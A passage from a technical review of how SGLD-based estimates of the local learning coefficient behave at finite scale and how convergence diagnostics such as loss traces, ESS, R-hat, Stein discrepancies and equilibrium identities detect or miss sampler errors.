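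The second test used a four-layer attention-only transformer, trained for 75,000 steps on the Pile, a large text collection. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLC of individual attention heads throughout training, at step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻³. For the head they show, the RMSProp version gave more consistent curves across step sizes than SGLD did, and fewer spikes in the loss. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version returned invalid numbers, whereas SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates.

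The true λ of an attention head is unknown, so this experiment can measure only the consistency of the estimates, not their accuracy. Consistency over a 30-fold range of ε is evidence against the simplest form of the dynamics reading, in which the estimate is proportional to ε. But the same sampler systematically overestimated λ at generic minima in the benchmark, so a stable estimate can still be biased.

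Lau and colleagues also compared estimates for ResNet18 without knowing the true values of λ. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. One would expect this if stronger implicit regularization lowers λ, but also if it lowers curvature and the short chains respond to curvature, so the result does not favour either explanation.

### The scale at which the estimate reads the volume law

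The definition of λ takes the tolerance on the loss to zero, but a sampler works at a finite excess loss, typically around λ/(nβ). To see what exact sampling measures there, let Z be the integral of exp(−nβ(L_n(w) − L_n(w*)) − γ|w − w*|²/2) over all parameters. Differentiating log Z gives

λ_π = −∂ log Z / ∂ log(nβ).

This identity holds at every nβ, so the estimate is the slope of log Z at one scale. It equals λ only if the slope has reached its limit at that scale.

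In a ten-layer network of width 1,000 with r = 250, λ is about 373,000, so the chain's mean excess loss at a million data points would be about 5. If the inputs have unit variance, the target's outputs have a mean squared length of around 250, so the estimate describes parameters that reproduce the target with an error of about 2%.

The scale can matter a lot when the quadratic term is small. For example, the loss 0.001w² + w⁴ has a non-degenerate minimum, so λ = ½. But exact sampling at a million data points gives 0.29, because the quartic term dominates at the width of the posterior. The estimate reaches 0.49 only at around two billion data points. A trained network can have many such directions, and an estimate close to ¼ per direction may describe its behaviour on the actual dataset better than the correct limit of ½ does.

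Multiplicity adds a slower correction. For large nβ, Z is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ)(log nβ)^(m−1), so

λ_π ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ).

At a million data points, each unit of the multiplicity m above 1 lowers the estimate by about 0.09. By Aoyagi's theorem, m is at most N²/4 + 1 in the equal-width networks with N layers, so with five layers the estimate falls by at most about 0.54. That is a few percent of λ in the smallest networks and far less in the others, so multiplicity can explain only a small part of the low estimates at special minima.

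*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) accounts for this correction in a test on u²v² with nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 0.25, using a target below the limiting value of ½. Integrating the localized posterior at these settings gives 0.43. Comparing a sampler's estimate with ½ would wrongly count the gap between 0.43 and ½ as sampler error.

### Sensitivity to β, γ and the step size

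The LLC estimate does not depend on β in the limit of large nβ. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which uses LLC estimates to study the compression of language models, reports that the estimate does vary with β in practice. According to the paper, the estimates may also be systematically biased, and the theoretical status of SGLD estimation is unclear.

An estimate that changes with β is not by itself evidence that the chain's dynamics determine it, because even exact sampling probes the volume law at a different scale when β changes. The two effects differ in size. If no direction has settled, doubling β doubles the estimate. For a settled chain on the loss 0.001w² + w⁴, nβ must increase by several orders of magnitude to cross from quartic to quadratic behavior and raise the estimate from ¼ to ½.

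Lowering nβ makes minibatch noise easier to control because, when s² = h, the noise term is nβ/b times the step-size term. This ratio was 145 in the earlier quadratic example. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses nβ = 30 and batches of 1,024, which gives a ratio of about 0.03.

The drawback of a small nβ is that it measures the loss landscape at a coarser scale. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 corresponds to a mean excess loss of 3.3, compared with 0.0014 at nβ = 72,400. With an excess loss of 3.3, the network may behave very differently from how it learned to behave in training.

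The same study chose its settings by varying ε and nβ on a few training runs and looking for a range where the estimate did not depend on ε. At a fixed k, a larger ε also lengthens the simulated time, so this plateau is evidence against both large step-size errors and unfinished mixing in directions that settle at times close to those simulated. It cannot rule out a flatter part of the landscape that has not yet begun to contribute to the estimate, as the ten-layer example shows.

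The final runs in that study used eight chains of 4,000 steps, with ε = 5×10⁻⁵ and γ = 0.01. In the quadratic model, directions with curvature below about 0.17 would not settle within 4,000 steps. The Gaussian term alone would put the threshold at 0.0003, so run length again determines which directions contribute to the estimate.

Known values for nonlinear networks would make it easier to judge such settings. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive formulas for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input, and apply them to modular addition. At a generic solution, each of the K hidden units has d + p weights, for d inputs and p outputs, and one scaling symmetry. As long as the network is not too wide, this gives

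λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

All of this comes from quadratic directions, so higher-order degeneracy is not an obstacle at such a solution, though trained solutions can be more degenerate. Cullen and colleagues also found that LLC estimates tracked the onset of generalization during training. An estimate can do this even if its absolute value is wrong, so tracking alone does not favour the equilibrium reading.

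*Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) proposes an estimator that doesn't require tuning β. On average, it was about as accurate as the estimators of Watanabe and Imai, and it had lower variance. It could reduce the random error from the dataset, but any estimator that uses samples from a chain still depends on whether the chain has converged.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

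Many applications apply the estimator to checkpoints during training, where the gradient is not zero. Cai works out the simplest case, a loss with constant slope g and no curvature. Exact sampling from the localized tempered posterior then gives the estimate

−(nβ)²|g|²/γ.

The value is negative, and γ determines its size. With a million data points, γ = 1 and a slope of 0.001, it is about −5,200. A run with εk = 0.001 would give about −2.6, because the chain has barely moved down the slope. Most of the error doesn't show up in a short run here, just as the more singular stratum didn't in the earlier valley example.

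Imai's variance estimator needs no baseline loss, but with a constant slope it gives the same number with a positive sign. Cai therefore calls such values finite-scale quantities and uses λ only for a settled chain at a stationary point in the limit of large nβ. The paper's own estimator estimates only the variance of the loss over the positions that a particular chain visited. It evaluates the loss on several fresh batches at each position and subtracts the variance between batches.

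In five training runs of a small network on handwritten digits, this corrected variance fell until the middle of training and then rose. Without the correction, the variance fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in every run. Noise in the loss readings made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value at epoch 40. This noise was large enough to reverse the apparent direction of change, which users usually consider the most reliable part of the result.

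The variance can also reveal errors that cancel in the mean. In the earlier example with 5 sharp and 19 soft directions, the mean loss gave an estimate of 12.03 for a true λ of 12. The variance estimator would give about 34 for the same chain, because squaring increases the weight of the inflated sharp directions.

### What the number means if it is not λ

On the finite-scale view, the estimate is an effective number of parameters at a chosen loss scale, not the limiting exponent. Lau and colleagues describe a related measure, the learning capacity of Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, as a finite-n version of the learning coefficient. For models with unknown λ, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing values within a shared context, varying one factor at a time.

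On this view, we lose some of the properties that make λ attractive. λ has a special role in free-energy theorems only as n grows. Its invariance under a smooth change of parameters also depends on the limit, and Lau and colleagues note that the volume at a fixed tolerance is not invariant.

They tested invariance by rescaling two adjacent layers of a ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude. The estimates stayed constant, but only with a preconditioner set by hand to offset the rescaling. This preconditioner makes the chain on the rescaled network largely equivalent to the chain on the original network, so the result is weak evidence about plain SGLD.

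Some disputes about the meaning of λ would remain even if it were measured perfectly. In response to a critique by Skalse (2023), Lau and colleagues stress that λ measures complexity relative to a particular model. In their example, the model is w⁸f_1(x) + (1 − w⁸)f_2(x), where f_1 is a simple function and f_2 is a random lookup table. The lookup table has a lower λ than the simple function, 1/16 compared with 1/2, because the model is far less sensitive to w near w = 0, where it equals f_2.

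Hitchcock and Hoogland regard why local sampling works as an open theoretical problem. They think the central question is what determines the chains' "effective support".

For a quadratic loss with small steps and full gradients, a direction with stiffness A has variance (1 − exp(−Aεk))/A after a time εk. Exact sampling with γ raised by 1/(εk) would give a variance of 1/(A + 1/(εk)). The first variance is always larger, but by at most 30%. A short run therefore acts much like a well-mixed chain with a stronger Gaussian term.

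This equivalence partly reconciles the two readings. The estimate depends on run length in the same way that it depends on γ, but it can still describe the geometry of a definite neighbourhood of w*. Two estimates are therefore comparable only if their runs use the same εk, nβ and γ, and a table of LLC values is incomplete without these settings.

The equivalence does not cover minibatch noise, which can inflate the contribution of sharp directions severalfold, or chains that move to a lower loss. It also does not guarantee that the effective neighbourhood is small. In a language-model experiment, Lau and colleagues used γ = 100 and a simulated time of 0.2, long enough for the Gaussian term to limit the spread. A weight that the loss does not constrain then has a standard deviation of 0.1. The model's hidden state has width 256, and ordinary initialization at that width gives weights of about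 0.06, so the chain can change unconstrained weights by more than their initial size.

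## Convergence diagnostics for SGLD chains

When λ is unknown, users have to judge a chain by its recorded output and by comparing it with further runs. No single diagnostic covers all five errors. The earlier quadratic example with 5 sharp and 19 soft directions (ε = 10⁻⁶, b = 500, 50,000 steps) is a good test case because large errors cancelled to give an estimate of 12.03 for a true value of 12.

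### Loss traces and effective sample size

A loss trace plots the loss against the step number. Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the run until the trace stops rising and discarding everything before that point. They warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a large underestimate. A trace also shows when a chain moves to a lower loss, if the drop is large compared with the scatter.

In the test case, the expected estimate rises by only 0.23 over the last 5,000 steps. A single reading, multiplied by nβ, scatters by about 6 even with exact losses, and by about 2,300 with minibatch losses and unit label noise, so the rise would not be visible in the trace. Step-size and minibatch errors are no easier to see, because they reach their full size within the first hundred steps and leave the trace flat at the wrong value.

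The effective sample size (ESS) of a set of correlated readings is the number of independent readings whose average would have the same random error. For N readings it is N/(1 + 2Σρ_j), where the autocorrelation ρ_j is the correlation between readings j steps apart. With exact losses, the last 5,000 steps have an ESS of about 184 in a sharp direction and about 0.02 in a soft one.

Minibatch losses don't show this difference. Fresh label noise at every step masks the autocorrelation, so the ESS of the recorded losses is near 5,000. That value is correct for calculating the random error of the average loss, but it doesn't measure how far the parameters have moved.

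Tuning the step size to maximise ESS can also make it far too large. In a quadratic direction with full gradients and ε = 2/A, the update multiplies the old position by zero. Every draw is then independent of the last, and ESS equals the number of steps. But the variance is 2/A, twice the correct value, so the estimate is 1 instead of ½.

### R-hat and the common starting point

R-hat compares several chains. The standard version splits each chain in half and computes W, the average variance within the halves, and B/N, the variance between their means, where N is the number of readings in each half. Then

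R-hat = √( ((N − 1)W/N + B/N) / W ).

R-hat approaches 1 as the chains' distributions become more similar. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size (ESS) above 400.

They also show that standard R-hat can miss a chain with the wrong spread. In one test, one of four chains had a third of the variance of the others, and R-hat stayed well below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. Their improved version replaces the readings with their ranks and also compares distances from the median, which reveals differences in spread. Detecting such differences matters for LLC estimation if R-hat is applied to the weights, because the estimate depends on their spread around w*, not their mean.

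The theory behind R-hat assumes that the chains start more widely spread than the target distribution, so that agreement between them means they no longer depend on where they started. LLC chains all start at w*, so they agree from the first step, and R-hat can only detect differences that develop later.

Suppose half of the directions have reached their equilibrium variance and the other half have reached only a fraction f of it. For quadratic directions and exact losses, R-hat is about √(1 + f²). At f = 0.1, R-hat is 1.005, which passes the test even though the estimate is 45% too low. At f = 0.34, R-hat is about 1.06, so it is better at detecting directions that are partly settled than those that have barely begun to spread. With noisy minibatch losses, the within-chain variance W is so large that R-hat stays at about 1.000 in both cases.

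Chains drift apart along exactly flat directions, so R-hat computed on individual weights is high even though these directions contribute nothing to λ.

Agreement between chains is also no evidence against bias from the step size or minibatch noise. In the sharp direction of the test case, every chain settles around 1.84 instead of 0.5, wherever it starts. *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version of $\hat{R}$ that compares chains quantile by quantile and catches some failures that other versions miss. It still compares chains with one another and not with the target, so it can't detect a bias they share.

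### Stein discrepancies

To detect a shared bias, a diagnostic has to use the target distribution itself. Gorham and Mackey proposed one in *Measuring Sample Quality with Stein's Method* (2015). For a vector-valued function f of the parameters, define

(Tf)(w) = f(w)·∇log π(w) + ∇·f(w).

For a target density π and a vector field f, let Tf = ∇·f + f·∇log π. Then π·Tf = ∇·(πf), which integrates to zero if πf vanishes far from the centre, so the mean of Tf under π is zero for every suitable f. The Stein discrepancy is the largest absolute average of Tf over the samples, for f in a chosen set. Computing it requires only the gradient of log π, which does not depend on π's unknown normalizing constant.

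A chain without a Metropolis correction converges to its own stationary distribution, π_ε, under which some of these averages are not zero. Running the chain longer does not hide the difference, because the calculation compares the samples with π rather than π_ε.

Gorham and Mackey (2017), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, use a version with a closed form. Write u_i for ∇log π(w_i), k_ij for a kernel (a similarity function) evaluated at samples w_i and w_j, and ∇_i for the derivative with respect to w_i. For N samples, the squared discrepancy is

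(1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j [ u_i·u_j k_ij + u_i·∇_j k_ij + u_j·∇_i k_ij + ∇_i·∇_j k_ij ].

In three or more dimensions, the kernel Stein discrepancy with the common Gaussian kernel can fall to zero for samples that never converge to the target, even if the target is a normal distribution. With the kernel (1 + |w − w′|²)^(−1/2), a discrepancy that falls to zero guarantees convergence if ∇log π is Lipschitz and pulls distant points together. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) calls this property convergence control. The guarantee does not cover deep linear networks, the main test case for LLC estimation, because their loss violates the Lipschitz condition.

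One of their experiments compares the Stein discrepancy with ESS for tuning an approximate slice sampler, which, like SGLD, saves computation but introduces bias. The target had two peaks. ESS was highest at the largest tolerance tested, 0.1, where the samples were far too spread out. The Stein discrepancy was lowest at 0.01, where the samples resembled the target best.

### The minibatch version and its noise

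The exact discrepancy needs a full-data gradient at every sample. For 1,000 samples and a million data points, that is a billion single-point gradients, 40 times as many as an SGLD run of 50,000 steps with b = 500. *Stochastic Stein Discrepancies* (Gorham, Raj and Mackey, 2020) replaces each full-data gradient with a minibatch estimate. With b = 500, this takes 500,000 single-point gradients, 2% of the number used in the run.

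Each sample needs its own independent batch. If all samples shared one batch, the discrepancy would measure convergence to the posterior for that batch alone. Gorham and colleagues prove that with independent batches, and under conditions similar to those for the exact discrepancy, the minibatch discrepancy still detects both convergence and non-convergence with probability one.

In a test on SGLD, the exact discrepancy and its minibatch versions, with batches of 1 and 10, all selected a step size of ε = 0.005. The test used a posterior with two peaks and 100 data points, with 50 chains of 1,000 steps for each step size. The version with batches of 1 needed a hundredth of the likelihood evaluations that the exact discrepancy did.

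Results on such small problems may not carry over to networks. One example has a sharp direction with h = 1 and an exactly flat direction, with γ = 1, a million data points and 1,000 independent samples. Random error in the sharp direction contributes about 72 to the squared discrepancy, even under perfect sampling. A chain that has not moved along the flat direction adds only about 1. Minibatch gradients with b = 500 and s² = 1 raise the random error to about 10,500. The discrepancy can therefore fail to detect incomplete mixing where the gradient of log π is small. A kernel that rescales directions could help, but choosing the scales requires knowing which directions are flat.

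### Wrong weights between separate regions

Stein discrepancies also barely detect wrong relative weights on well-separated regions. If the samples have density μ, integration by parts shows that the mean of Tf equals the mean of f·∇log(π/μ). By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most the root mean square of |f| times the square root of the relative Fisher information FI(μ‖π).

In the earlier example with two normal distributions centred at −10 and +10, the weights were 3/4 and 1/4 instead of equal, and the Fisher information was below 10⁻¹⁹. For functions f of size at most 1, the Stein discrepancy is therefore below 3×10⁻¹⁰. Random error falls as 1/√N, so detecting the wrong weights with this discrepancy would take about 10¹⁹ independent samples.

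Gorham and Mackey's own test, which gives a more favourable impression, used two overlapping normal distributions centred at −1.5 and +1.5. They drew samples from only one, and the discrepancy stayed clearly above zero, but those samples reached the region between the two centres.

### A cheap identity at equilibrium

Taking f(w) = w − w* gives the equilibrium identity used earlier to calculate the step-size bias, which also works as a diagnostic that costs almost nothing. The divergence of f is d, so under exact sampling

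E[(w − w*)·(nβ∇L_n(w) + γ(w − w*))] = d.

One convergence check averages the product of the displacement from the minimum and the gradient of the negative log posterior along a given direction. An SGLD chain already has both vectors in memory at every step. In a quadratic direction with curvature A, exact posterior samples give an average of 1. A settled chain with step size ε and full gradients gives 1/(1 − εA/4), which is 1.018 in the sharp direction at ε = 10⁻⁶. With minibatches of b = 500, it gives 3.69.

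While the chain is still spreading, the earlier formula for SGLD gains another term. Let ĝ be the minibatch estimate of ∇U for step k, and let R_k be the mean of |w_k − w*|². Then

E[(w_k − w*)·ĝ] = d + (ε/4) E|ĝ|² − (R_{k+1} − R_k)/ε.

This equation holds whether or not the chain has settled, so checking that it balances does not test convergence. The last two terms are useful because the first of them measures the effect of the step size and minibatch noise, and the second measures how fast the chain is still spreading.

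In the test case, the left side is 24.9, close to the correct 24, because two errors nearly cancel in the total, as they do in the estimate of λ. The two terms are +13.4 and −12.6, so recording them separately makes both errors visible.

A second, independent minibatch at the same position separates the step-size error from the minibatch error. The product of the two gradient estimates averages to |∇U|² because their noise is independent. In the sharp direction, the step-size error is 0.07 and the minibatch error is 2.62.

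Exactly flat directions make the identity less useful. After a simulated time of 0.001 with γ = 1, each one contributes about 0.001 instead of 1, so in a network with millions of flat directions the total falls far below d. This shortfall does not harm the estimate of λ, but it can hide a shortfall that does. The identity also holds for each coordinate separately, so users can apply it to one layer at a time. However, flat directions usually combine weights from several layers.

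This diagnostic also fails to detect that a chain is sampling the wrong region. If the chain settles in another basin and almost never visits the basin's boundary, the average there is again d.

### Temperature checks

Physicists call the left side of the identity, divided by d, the configurational temperature, and it should equal 1. In the test case it is 3.69 in the sharp directions and 0.34 in the soft ones, so an average over all directions can be close to 1 even when neither group's value is.

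Samplers with momentum allow a second check, the kinetic temperature, which compares the variance of the momentum with its intended value. It can disagree with the configurational temperature. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's printed pseudocode for the momentum sampler SGHMC, friction and injected noise keep the variance of each momentum coordinate near its intended value, ε. However, the drift is (ε/2)∇U, when it should be ε∇U for that variance. For small steps, the stationary density is then proportional to exp(−U/2) instead of exp(−U). The kinetic temperature would be 1 and the configurational temperature 2, and a quadratic direction would contribute 1 to the estimate instead of ½.

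Hitchcock and Hoogland nevertheless found SGHMC accurate at generic minima. Either their code differs from the pseudocode, or incomplete mixing offsets the higher temperature. A configurational check would show which explanation is correct.

Minibatch gradients are safe to use in these checks only if the batch is independent of the position. The gradient for the next step meets this condition if a new batch is drawn at every step. The batch used for the previous step does not, because it helped determine the current position, and evaluating its gradient there would give −1.55 in the sharp direction instead of 3.69. Cycling through fixed batches causes a smaller error of about 0.07 per direction.

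### Re-running the chain

Changing one setting at a time tests the estimate directly and requires no new theory. The table lists the expected estimates for the test case at the end of each run.

| Change from the original run | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| ε halved, k doubled | 8.6 |
| b doubled | 8.7 |
| k doubled | 13.9 |
| γ raised from 1 to 10 | 11.5 |
| β halved | 5.7 |

Halving ε while doubling k roughly halves the step-size and minibatch errors and leaves the mixing error almost unchanged. If the first two errors are proportional to ε, extrapolating to ε = 0 gives 2 × 8.65 − 12.03 = 5.3, which is almost exactly what the diffusion would give after the same simulated time. The remaining gap to 12 comes mostly from unfinished mixing, as the rise after doubling k confirms.

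The γ test is weaker here because increasing γ reduces the equilibrium contribution of the soft directions but also speeds up mixing, which partly cancels that reduction. Changing β has a large effect because unfinished mixing and minibatch noise both make the estimate grow with β. With exact sampling, the estimate would be 10.9 at the original settings and would fall only to 9.9 if β were halved.

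Telling an average of 11.5 from one of 12.0 takes about 30 independent chains per setting, because one chain's average over its last 5,000 steps has a random error of about 1.0 even without label noise. When only γ changes between two runs, using the same batches and injected noise in both reduces the number of chains needed.

Starting chains from displaced points restores some of the spread that R-hat requires. One way is to take the final position of an ordinary run and double its distance from w* in every direction. In the test case, the variance in the soft directions is 34% of its equilibrium value at the end of the ordinary run, and doubling the distance raises it to 135%. After another 50,000 steps, it is 123% in the displaced chain and 56% in a chain continued without displacement. The correct value lies between these two, and their gap shows how much mixing remains.

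Displacing a chain works less well in a curved valley, because a straight displacement moves it off the valley floor. The displaced chain falls back quickly but may land in a different stratum or basin. A small displacement avoids this, but then both chains can approach equilibrium from below.

Doubling k once or twice can also miss directions that have not begun to contribute, as in the ten-layer network of the last section.

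### What LLC users check

Lau and colleagues recommend tracking the probability that the Metropolis-adjusted algorithm would accept each step, while keeping every step. They suggest computing it on about one step in twenty and aiming for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. They mistakenly advise increasing the step size if acceptance is too low, when it should be decreased. Their formula for the proposal density also assumes noise of variance 2ε, but their SGLD update adds noise of variance ε, so the formula needs ε/2 in place of ε.

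In the quadratic model, this target becomes stricter as the number of sharp directions grows. An acceptance rate of 0.9 corresponds to a step-size error of about 2.5% with 1,000 equally sharp directions and 0.25% with a million.

The acceptance rate does not detect minibatch noise. In one sharp direction with ε = 10⁻⁶ and b = 500, it stays above 99% even though the estimate is 3.7 times too high. This holds whether the rate is computed on the full dataset or only on the batch that produced the step.

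Other checks catch impossible estimates. λ can't exceed d/2, so any estimate above that is wrong. This limit is loose for degenerate networks. With ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 250, an estimate could be 13 times too high and still pass. A negative estimate means that the chain found a lower loss than at w*, or that errors in the loss readings are larger than the result. Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent runs by hand in their ResNet18 experiments and report that these were too rare to change the curves. The 5% rule for discarding chains, described earlier, is a stricter version of this check.

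Spikes in the loss and invalid numbers (NaN) indicate numerical instability. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning failed obviously above a certain step size, with large spikes and estimates orders of magnitude above d/2. They consider such obvious failure an advantage because it warns users who don't know λ. In their language-model test, described in the last section, plain SGLD could fail without this warning.

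However, preconditioned SGLD can fail silently. The Adam version also rescales each weight, but its accuracy declined gradually and its loss traces showed no obvious problem. Plain SGLD sometimes fails visibly, since many of its runs on deep linear networks returned NaN.

Label noise may make silent failures much more common than the deep linear benchmarks suggest. With full gradients, the error in the sharp direction exceeds 10% only when the step size is within a factor of 11 of the value at which the chain diverges. With b = 500 and unit label noise, that factor is about 1,400, and the chain is stable and returns finite numbers over the whole range.

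### Errors and diagnostics

The table assumes that all chains start at w*, except in the row for displaced starts.

| Diagnostic | Step size | Minibatch noise | Unfinished mixing | Wrong region | Target differs from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss trace | Only near instability | No | If the rise exceeds the scatter | If the loss changes enough during the run | No |
| ESS | No | No | With exact losses | No | No |
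| R-hat | No | No | Weakly | If chains end in different regions | No |
| Stein discrepancy | Yes | Yes | Weakly in flat directions | Barely, if regions are well separated | No |
| Equilibrium identity, with its terms recorded separately | Yes | Yes | Yes, but harmless flat directions also count | No | No |
| Acceptance probability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ε halved, k doubled | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
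| k doubled | No | No | Yes, except on a plateau | If the chain moves during the longer run | No |
| γ or β varied | β only | β only | Yes, mixed with other effects | Larger γ can prevent the move | Partly |
| Displaced starts | No | No | Yes, if the displacement is large enough | Can cause it | No |
| NaN, spikes, estimates above d/2 | Only near instability | Only if extreme | No | No | No |
| Negative estimates | No | No | No | After a large enough fall in loss | If w* is not a minimum |
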